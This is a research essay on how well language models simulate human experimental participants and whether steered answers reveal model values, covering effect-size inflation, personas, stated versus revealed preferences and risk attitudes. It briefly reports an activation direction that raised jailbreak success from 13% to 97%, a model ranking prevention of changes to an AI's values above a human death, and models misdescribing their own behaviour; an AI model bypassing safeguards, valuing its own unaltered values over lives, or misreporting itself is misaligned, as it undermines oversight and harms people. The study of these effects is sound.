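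The persona told the model that it was a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit, who wanted to do their best and answer honestly. These are the averages with and without it:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini as a student | GPT-5 | GPT-5 as a student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes while learning | 40% | 70% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Picked the same potion again | 54% | 53% | 33% | 93% | 95% |
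| Complete cycles through the six potions | 1.98 | 1.56 | 10.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses that followed a systematic order | 13.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Correct recipes in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 98% | 22% | 23% |

The persona hardly changed how GPT-5 played. With or without it, GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed the same potion for the rest of the game, which explains why it scored well while learning but poorly in the test. It ran with minimal reasoning effort, so it might do better with more.

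The student persona changed Gemini's behavior a lot and mostly made it a worse imitation of people. Gemini had repeated potions about as often as people did, but with the persona it repeated them much less. It also did less systematic testing of recipes, which it had already done too rarely. The clearest overshoot was in the number of cycles, in which a player rehearses the potions in a fixed order. People did this about twice per game on average, and Gemini had been close to that. With the persona it did so more than ten times, which would take up about 60 of its 144 choices. A few measures improved slightly, such as how evenly it spread its choices over the potions.

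The instruction to do one's best may explain this better than the word "student", since a very diligent participant would rehearse every recipe in turn. When Molinaro and colleagues left out the persona and had Gemini reason step by step instead, its behavior changed in the same direction. It repeated a potion only 30% of the time and completed 4.4 cycles.

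## How much of the excess is real, and what reduces it?

Gemini's excess in the potion game is clearly real, because the researchers measured it in plain counts. Most comparisons between models and people instead report Cohen's d, which can be larger for a model either because its answers shift further or because they vary less.

In this invented example, a persuasive text raises people's support for a policy on a seven-point scale, and two models read the same text:

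| | Average before | Average after | Shift | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Model A moved exactly as far as people did, and its d is five times theirs only because its answers vary less. Model B moved six times as far as people did. This difference isn't visible in the last column alone, where the two models seem to have much the same problem.

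Many models combine the two, and then the factors multiply:

model's d / people's d = (model's shift / people's shift) × (people's spread / model's spread)

If a model shifts twice as far as people do, with half their spread, its d is four times as large as theirs. On a logarithmic scale, the larger shift and the smaller spread each account for half of this inflation.

### Repeated answers from one model

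In a human experiment, the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between people, but when a researcher sends one prompt to a model 100 times, it reflects only the randomness in how the model picks tokens. The researcher controls that randomness through a setting called temperature, so they can change d without changing the model or the task. At a temperature of zero, the answers are normally identical, so the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

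The difference in spread is large. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people and models rate how ethical 30 actions were, from −4 to +4. The standard deviation of people's ratings was between 1.0 and 2.4 for each action. Over ten runs of GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.26 or less for 29 of the 30 actions.

A small spread also makes tiny shifts statistically significant. With 100 answers per condition, a shift of only 0.06 points would be significant for Model A, compared with 0.28 for people. Collecting more samples from the model lowers this threshold further without adding any new respondents. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises against basing the sample size on the raw number of responses, since responses from one model aren't independent.

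Researchers should report the raw shift and both standard deviations beside d. If they want one comparable number, they can divide the model's shift by the human standard deviation, which gives 0.5 for Model A and 3.0 for Model B.

### Published experiments, rerun on models

The best-known evidence of inflated effects comes from Cui, Li and Zhou (2024). *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* reran 156 published experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, with as many model responses as there had been participants. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects were significant and in the original direction, compared with 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. An older comparison, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), found a similar 76% for main effects but only 27% for interactions.

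The models' effects were also two to three times as large as people's. Where the original experiment found no significant effect, the models produced one 68% to 83% of the time. Cui and colleagues suggest that models may pick up real effects that noise hides in people, or may give false positives. Their measure of effect size is standardised, like d, so it can't show how much of the excess came from a larger shift rather than less varied responses.

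These results bear only indirectly on stated dispositions, because Cui and colleagues left out experiments that prime an emotion or a motive, the closest human equivalent of telling a model that it is afraid.

### A thousand people and their simulations

A newer study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), separates shift from spread. In it, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in long surveys and took part in five experiments. The researchers then had a model imitate each person in the same experiments. The first analysis used GPT-4o, and the current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

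In one set of simulations, Opus knew only a person's demographics, such as age, race and politics. In another, it had the interview and the survey answers, minus any answers it had to predict. These are the values of d:

| Experiment | People | Demographics only | Survey and interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent and judgements of harm | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Unfairness and emotional reactions | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.71 |
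| Perceived benefits of stepping into a conflict | 0.90 | 7.38 | 5.18 |
| Dehumanisation and willingness to harm | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.62 |

The median ratio of the simulated d to the human d was 8.2 with demographics only and 4.9 with the survey and interview. The implausibly large d of 32.37 arose because all 513 simulations in one condition chose an option that only 1 of 539 chose in the other. Responses within each condition therefore barely varied, and d is the difference between conditions divided by that variation.

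Across the four experiments in which people clearly reacted, smaller spread accounted for 54% of the inflation with demographics only and 37% with the survey and interview. The rest came from larger shifts. In those four experiments the median ratios were 11.7 and 5.3, and splitting them in the same proportions gives a rough idea of the two factors:

| | Ratio of d | Factor from smaller spread | Factor from larger shift |
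|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 11.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Survey and interview | 5.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

By this estimate, most of the improvement came from restoring the missing variety, and the simulated people still shifted nearly three times as far as the real ones. The split can't be exact, because in two of the experiments the outcome was a choice between options. Such answers vary less as they approach unanimity, so a larger shift itself reduces the spread. Even a generous allowance for this effect leaves a real excess.

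Using a more capable model didn't reduce the excess. With the interviews alone, the median ratio was 3.3 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for Opus 5.5, although Opus predicted individual survey answers better (69% against 66%). Opus gave the same survey answer 96% of the time when the researchers ran it twice, while the participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time after two weeks.

Not every model overshoots. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared how 522 people and three models rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. In people, the label explained about 0.3% of the variance in ratings left over after the other factors. It explained 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's share was about 56 times the human one, but shares of variance go up with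 the square of the effect, so its reaction was roughly eight times as large in terms of d.

Researchers who use simulations to plan a study will recruit too few participants if the simulations overshoot. The number needed per condition is roughly 16/d², so overestimating d by a factor of five makes the planned study 25 times too small. For the experiment on power and trust, detecting the human effect requires 145 participants per condition, but the simulations with survey and interview data imply that 8 would be enough.

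### Telling the model more about the person

Activation steering gave gentler results than a fear prompt, but someone who can only change the context could try describing the person in more detail.

By Park and colleagues' measure, the survey and interview removed 46% of the excess in d (95% interval 27% to 73%). A short self-description from each participant lowered the median ratio from 8.2 to 5.8, so most of the gain didn't require a two-hour interview. But the self-descriptions predicted participants' survey answers no better than demographics did, which suggests that almost any individual detail spreads the simulations out.

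More variety makes simulated answers look more realistic, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimated treatment effects accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared realism with accuracy in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Realism was a poor guide to the accuracy of the effects, especially for what people did rather than what they thought.

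Self-reports also failed in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting a person's choice was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the survey and interview. Guessing the group's average for everyone would have given 0.28. The averages show what went wrong:

| | People | No information | Demographics only | Survey and interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
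| Money sent in the trust game | 68% | 50% | 54% | 52% |
| Money contributed to the public good | 74% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 64% | 100% | 98% | 70% |

Opus mostly behaved much as it did with no information about the person. The self-reports moved it much closer to people's behavior only in the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps an interview about someone's life doesn't help much in predicting how they will split $5 with a stranger, or the model's default behavior in these well-known games is too strong for a description to change. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

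### Fine-tuning on human answers

Further training on people's answers can remove the excess more thoroughly. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews, surveys and experimental answers of some participants and tested it on others. The median ratio fell to 1.0.

The trained model still got individual experiments wrong. It doubled the effect of perceived intent (a ratio of 2.0) and lost the effect of unfairness altogether (0.0). Its training also included other people's answers to the same five experiments, so the results don't show that it could predict a new one. A version trained with demographics alone had a median ratio of 0.0, because it erased most of the effects. Under the researchers' scoring, this closed 86% of the gap, since 0.0 is closer to 1 than 8.2 is. In the games, the version trained on the interviews and surveys gave nearly everyone the same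 answer. It sent 90% of the money in the trust game, where people sent 68%.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a broader attempt that does better on new experiments. The researchers trained it partly on 63 published experiments. Journals rarely publish each participant's answers, so the researchers generated virtual participants whose answers matched the published averages and standard deviations. The training therefore targets the spread of answers as well as the shift in their average.

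On 25 effects from eight experiments left out of its training, Chiron's d was off by 0.22 on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the general-purpose models. This is a large improvement, but 0.22 is still more than half of an effect of 0.4, which is typical of the five experiments above. The test experiments were also of the same general kind as the training ones, in which participants read a scenario and respond to it.

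A model trained on human answers can still predict them poorly when the wording is unfamiliar. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Schröder and colleagues gave it their 30 actions in the original wording and again with small changes that altered the meaning, such as cutting off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the originals and 0.61 on the altered versions. The changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and Centaur's by 1.25, so here the model reacted too little. Llama without the extra training did about as well as Centaur.

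### Correcting with a human sample

Neither a better prompt nor fine-tuning guarantees a correct estimate in a new experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that small errors can seriously distort an estimate if they differ between the groups a researcher is comparing. It cites a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

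They favour statistical calibration, which measures the model's error on real participants and subtracts it. In the simplest version,

corrected shift = simulated shift in a large sample − (simulated shift − human shift) in a small shared sample

Suppose 10,000 simulated people shift by 3.0 points. Another 200 people, all real, shift by 0.5, and simulations of them shift by 2.9. The model overshoots by about 2.4, and subtracting that from 3.0 gives a corrected estimate of 0.6. The overshoot cancels out however large it is, provided the 200 are a random sample of the population being studied and both sets of simulations use the same model and prompt.

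This method requires running the experiment on a human sample first. The simulations only make the estimate more precise, and the gain depends on how well they predict individuals. With unlimited simulations and the best weighting, the variance of an estimated average falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.6 would cut the variance by 36%. In the economic games, the correlation within a game averaged 0.11 even with the survey and interview, which would cut it by about 1%.

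### Using simulations only to rank interventions

A researcher who wants to know which of ten messages works best may not care about the size of the effects. If a model exaggerated every effect fivefold, it would still rank the messages correctly.

The exaggeration varies by effect. With the survey and interview, Opus's simulated effect was twice the human one for perceived intent and seven times the human one for unfairness. Opus ranked the largest and smallest of the five effects correctly, but perceived intent came second among people and fourth in the simulations. The three middle effects were close together in people, so their true order is uncertain. The correlation between simulated and human effects was 0.92, but with only five experiments the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99.

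Hullman and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.85 and 0.5 from two much larger collections of experiments. If effects are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to ordering a random pair correctly 82% of the time, and a correlation of 0.5 to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten messages with the same purpose probably differ less than experiments on unrelated subjects do, which would make them harder to rank.

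Ranking groups of people by how strongly they react is even riskier. Park and colleagues checked 30 differences between subgroups, such as whether an effect was larger in women than in men. The simulations with survey and interview data produced 12 significant differences, and 11 of them didn't appear among the participants.

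## Does a steered answer show what the model values?

Comparing a simulation with real people shows how well a model imitates them, but not what the model itself values. Llama-3.1-8B gave away 22% of its money when a prompt called it selfish. This doesn't show that the model itself is selfish, because the prompt assigned it that trait.

To steer a model, you choose context that will change its answer, and you succeed if the answer moves. To measure a value, you change things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, and you succeed if the answer stays the same. (A "value" here is just a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others. It doesn't require the model to feel anything.)

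In the simplest case, the two add up:

log-odds of a choice = b + s

Here b is the model's default tendency and s is the push from the prompt. A steered answer shows only their sum. Suppose a prompt calls a model reckless and the model then takes the safe option half the time, so the sum is zero. Perhaps b was 3 and s was −3, and the model would have taken the safe option 95% of the time without the prompt. Or perhaps both were zero, so the model had no preference and the prompt had no effect.

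### Risk personas in a race to build AI

A game about competing AI companies shows how easily steering and measuring get confused. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. In each round, two companies choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a company forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and also pays more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards it has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but it may then lose everything, with probability

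q = p × (share of its rounds played unsafe)

The maximum risk p is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. If p is 60%, a winner that played unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40% chance of losing everything. A company that finishes behind gets no prize but keeps its earlier earnings.

Pham and colleagues distinguish three variables in this study that could easily be called "risk preference." The first is a person's willingness to take risks, which the earlier experiment measured before the race with a paid choice between gambles. The second is p, the risk built into the game. The third is the risk persona, a description of the company's executive that the researchers wrote into the model's prompt, set at one of six levels from most to least cautious.

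The human measure was nearly unrelated to how people played. Across 341 participants, each step up the gambling scale went with a 0.4-point fall in the percentage of unsafe moves, and the correlation was −0.015 (p = 0.79). The personas, by contrast, had enormous effects:

| Model | Rise in unsafe moves, most to least cautious persona | Persona coefficient, controlling for p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 points | 0.93 |
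| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 points | not estimated |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 points | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 points | not estimated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 points | not estimated |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 points | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 points | not estimated |

The coefficients come from logistic models, so they are in log-odds. If they give the effect of one step on the persona scale, each step multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 2.5 for GPT-5-nano, 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano and 7.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. The personas therefore had an effect beyond that of the risk built into the game, at least in these three models.

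Pham and colleagues conclude that a risk persona acts as a "strong policy prompt" and isn't evidence of a stable risk preference. Their data support this. GPT-5.6 Terra played unsafe less often than any other model under the most cautious persona, but more often than almost any other under the least cautious one. If the personas revealed a trait that each model already had, the models' ranking probably wouldn't change so much. In related races with three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85% of the time without a persona and about 3% of the time with the two most cautious ones. Someone who saw only the second figure would wrongly conclude that the model rarely plays unsafe by default.

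Even without a persona, a single average can mislead. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in 33% of its early rounds, but it almost always did so when p was 10% and almost never when p was 90%. Its choices depended on the odds, so the 33% reflects which versions of the game the researchers included rather than moderate caution.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is not direct. The experiment measured people's attitude to risk once and then left them alone, while the models were shown the persona in every round. A closer comparison would be to tell people to play as a reckless executive, and they would probably play recklessly too. Also missing is a test of whether the models' choices between the same gambles, made without a persona, predict their play. They might not, but people's choices didn't predict their play either, and few would conclude from this that people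 have no attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one model in detail, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't in the table. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. The larger models may do much better, but a model can follow an instruction to be bold without understanding the game.

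### Steady answers that predict little

A measure of a value should give the same result when repeated, depend little on wording, and predict choices in other situations. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies the standards of human psychological testing to language models, groups the first two under reliability. It distinguishes reliability from validity, which is whether a test measures what its designer intended. For example, a test for sycophancy might only measure politeness.

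Language models' answers can be highly repeatable and still fail to predict their behavior. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and the models' scores on these traits barely changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

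To see whether the scores predicted behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same traits. The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. On guardedness, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

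Noisy ratings can't explain these low correlations. If one measure has reliability r₁ and the other r₂, random error limits the correlation between them to about √(r₁ × r₂). For guardedness that limit was nearly 0.8, and the ratings agreed well with those of other language models acting as judges. Only verbosity had a reasonable correlation, at 0.40. With 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is uncertain, but the average is clearly low.

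Asking a model about itself may also change what is being measured. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked directions for states such as happiness and interest in the activations of eight small models over ten-turn conversations. Asking a model to rate its state from 0 to 9 moved the internal reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The model's rating was much more closely related to the reading after the question than to the one before. A question about the length of the last reply moved the reading just as far, so the cause seems to be the change of subject more than anything emotional. The study measured states rather than values, but the problem is general, because any question used to measure a model also adds new context.

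### The same gamble in other words

Rewording a question has impressively little effect on the newest models' answers. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They recorded the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. Then they reworded the question in 37 ways and, in 31 other versions, added a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer.

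GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at practically the same point every time. Claude Opus 5's switching point varied more, by about 0.9 tokens across the wordings, even with the most extreme fifth excluded.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the stable models were probably just calculating the gamble's average payout, since they switched almost exactly at that average of 10 tokens. A calculation gives the same result however someone phrases the question, so the models' stability may not reflect a settled attitude to risk. Results from older GPT models support this explanation, because those models came closer to the average payout when the format made the calculation easier, for example when they could write out their reasoning first.

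These models don't pursue a higher average payout everywhere, as they should if they valued it above everything else. With gambles in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk when the average payout was $10, but it would give up about 8% of the average to avoid risk at $10 million. It and Gemini were strongly cautious when managing a teachers' pension fund. Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.8 when playing for a person. These differences may be sensible, since someone else's pension deserves more care than a few tokens, but they mean that a consistent answer to one gamble doesn't predict the answer to another.

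Changing the task around a choice can have a similar effect, even when the model isn't assigned a persona. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. In one experiment, the models compared countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30.

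A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and the end of a disease. The broad order stayed very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Trhlik and colleagues weren't surprised, because earlier research had found that language models generally put saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. The finer trade-offs varied more. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none under the other three conditions.

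Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, meaning how many units of one outcome a model treats as worth one unit of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. That probably overstates the instability, because taking the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates always produces a gap, and the ratio can vary greatly when one outcome is worth close to nothing. When two conditions were compared at a time, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Even this is a large change for something that other researchers had presented as a fixed property of a model.

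The condition with no writing task wasn't a neutral baseline either. It produced formal, heavily hedged reasoning, rather like the school essays, and only the Reddit task's rankings differed more from the others. A model's default behaviour is therefore how it behaves in one particular context, and measuring its values requires testing it in several.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, apply this to language models. They ask a model about a general principle, then give it concrete cases and calculate

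deviation = |share of cases decided by the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

If a model endorses a principle in 90% of its general answers but follows it in 50% of cases, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A model's answer to a specific case can differ from its answer to the general question without being inconsistent. In one example, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the cases a car must hit two people to save five. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, and the model then chooses a partner as "Peter". It would be reasonable to answer that most people care more about looks than money but that Peter doesn't.

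Gu and colleagues put the general question and the cases in separate conversations because, they explain, the model tends to stay consistent with its first answer when they share one. The stated preference would then steer the revealed one, and the two would seem to match more closely than they do.

How well the two match also depends on which answers a model may give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. For stated preferences, the models compared the values in the abstract, two at a time. For revealed preferences, they chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflict. Each method produced a ranking from 1 to 16, and the researchers compared the two with Spearman's rank correlation:

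ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. With 16 values, a ρ of 0.2 means a typical value is about six places away in the other ranking, which is hardly better than chance. At 0.7, it is between three and four places away.

When the models had to pick a side every time, ρ for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when Mahajan and colleagues let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. The forced answers had evidently included many near-random choices, which distorted the ranking.

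Allowing the same two answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect. Many models then avoided choosing so often that little was left to rank, and ρ fell to around zero or below. So a model's values can appear to guide its choices or to be unrelated to them, depending on the answer options. Neither result is simply wrong, since a model that answers "it depends" about truthfulness and privacy may have no general ranking of the two.

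Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by steering. They put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and ran the dilemmas again. If the ranking described what the model valued, this should have either narrowed the gap or had no effect. A few small models moved closer to their stated ranking, but many others moved further away, including all the Claude models.

The researchers suggest that the list was too weak to override the models' existing habits and may have interfered with their decisions. They point to earlier work in which a system prompt improved the match by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. The model also has to decide how much of each value is at stake, which a ranking of 16 abstract words doesn't specify. For example, if telling a patient's family the truth would breach the patient's privacy, a small breach of the higher-ranked value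 may matter less than a large breach of the lower one. Some of the rankings may also have been partly arbitrary, because the models had declined to choose in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. Whatever the reason, researchers have to measure the effects of a model's description of its own values, as they would with any other prompt.

### Default and prompted values inside the network

If prompting only brought out a value the model already had, default and prompted values should look the same internally. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the ten values in Schwartz's theory. The researchers gave models about 26,000 real user questions, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt to prioritise a value such as achievement or security. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into those that expressed the value and those that didn't, and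 the difference between the two groups' average activations gave a value vector. The researchers calculated a default vector from the replies given without a system prompt and a prompted vector from the replies given with one.

A prompted value is at least partly genuine. The two vectors for the same value overlapped, and the overlap seems to carry the value's meaning. When the researchers mapped the overlap for all ten values, related ones such as benevolence and universalism were close together, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts.

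To find out what else each vector contained, Han and colleagues removed its overlap with the other and steered Qwen2.5-7B with the remainder. The figures show how much this raised scores for the target value, averaged over five languages:

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Default without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
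| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Prompted without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without their overlap, the prompted vector kept most of its effect on questionnaire answers, while the default vector lost most of its effect. In free-form answers, both lost about half, so the difference may have more to do with the questionnaire format than with values.

Subtracting the default vector from the prompted one gives better evidence that the two differ. The result pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, so much of what prompting adds isn't specific to any one value. Han and colleagues suspected that it was general obedience to instructions. They added the average of these differences to Llama-3.1-8B while giving it harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged it to comply. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 97%. Adding the same direction also made models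 better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation.

The parts specific to default values instead responded to situations that involve a value without naming it, such as someone persisting with a project after a setback. They also led to more varied wording, with "work" and "project" where the prompted vector produced "achievement" and "goals".

A steered answer therefore seems to reflect both the model's values and its willingness to do as told, and a score on a values questionnaire can't separate the two. These models are small and fairly old, though. A "default" value is only one that nobody prompted for, and the model might not keep to it under pressure.

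### Evidence for a lasting attitude to risk

The best case for stable dispositions comes from Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models and 100 people three different tasks: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. Using both measures distinguishes a model that rates the danger low from one that rates it high but takes the risk anyway.

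For each model, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve E(x), the expected decision at danger level x, with the danger rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the model's risk attitude:

attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone but the most cautious in the other two. The researchers report perfect agreement (W = 1.00) after leaving it out.

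The result holds up even though it leaves out the one model that doesn't fit, which is usually a bad sign. If the orders were random, five particular models would rank in the same order on all three tasks once in 14,400 times. Since any one of the six could have been dropped, the chance is at most 1 in 2,400. So something about these models carries over from the drone task to the hospital task.

A model's apparent boldness may not reflect its attitude to risk, however, because the measure relies on the model's own danger ratings. A model that gives higher ratings than the others in every task, but acts as they do, will seem consistently bold because it appears to accept more danger. Sun and colleagues separately measured how strongly the models responded to rising danger, and the models' ranking on that measure changed across tasks.

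This result can be reconciled with the shifting answers in the other studies. A hospital setting may make every model more cautious without changing which model is the most cautious. Sun and colleagues found that the order of the models was stable, while most of the instability Mikaelson and colleagues found was in the level of caution. Part of their data also shows a stable order. In gambles for dollars, Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious than Opus 5, and Opus 5 was more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol, at both $10 and $10 million. But the order changed when the gambles were for tokens, where Sonnet was neutral and Opus was cautious.

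Sun and colleagues didn't test personas, so nobody knows whether the order they found would stay the same if the models were given one. The race study suggests it would change, given how far GPT-5.6 Terra moved relative to the other models.

### Does resistance show how strong a value is?

Overriding a model's default with a prompt doesn't show that the default reflected no values. An honest person can play a liar on stage, and we don't judge their honesty by the performance. In the formula, s can be large whatever the value of b. Evidence against stable values comes instead from choices that change with a writing task or a currency when nobody has asked the model to play someone else.

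A model that resists steering doesn't necessarily hold its values strongly. Suppose two models still choose a fair split 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1, after a prompt calls them selfish. The first has a strong default of b = 4, and the prompt shifted its answer a lot (s = −3). The second has a weak default of b = 1, and its answer didn't move (s = 0). The second model resisted the prompt completely, even though its default preference for a fair split is weaker.

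Models differ in how readily they follow system prompts, even on trivial matters such as which language to answer in. A model can also resist steering because it fails to recognise what a persona would choose, as Dierking and colleagues found in their post-training experiments.

A model's resistance to steering can also depend on the language of the prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet was one of the two hardest models to steer in *VALUEFLOW*. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested it with personas that favoured either government power or individual rights. It resisted them in English, but in other languages its answers varied much more with the persona. This is more likely because its safety training was mostly in English than because it is less committed to human rights in other languages, so its resistance may not measure the strength of that commitment.

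Resistance may also protect the model's usual character more than any one value. When Lu and colleagues steered their three models' activations away from the Assistant, all three took on assigned roles more readily, and Qwen 3 32B invented a birthplace and years of work experience. This single change weakened resistance to a wide range of roles, which would be unlikely if each value produced its own separate resistance.

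"Resistance" to steering can mean two different things. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's answers to a moral questionnaire differed between personas (susceptibility) and how steady they were within a single persona (robustness). Robustness varied more than tenfold between models and depended almost entirely on the model's family. Susceptibility varied much less, with the most susceptible model only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. A model can therefore answer very consistently within each persona and still give very different moral answers when the persona changes.

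A fairer test of a value's strength would estimate b and s separately. A researcher could measure the model's default choices in several ordinary contexts, select a value and a trivial preference, such as tea over coffee, with equally firm defaults, and then try to steer both with the same kind of prompt. If "You are selfish" moved the log-odds by 1 and "You prefer coffee" moved them by 5, something other than a general reluctance to follow prompts would be making the first choice harder to change. The researcher would still have to check that the model understood both prompts, and repeat the test in more than one language.
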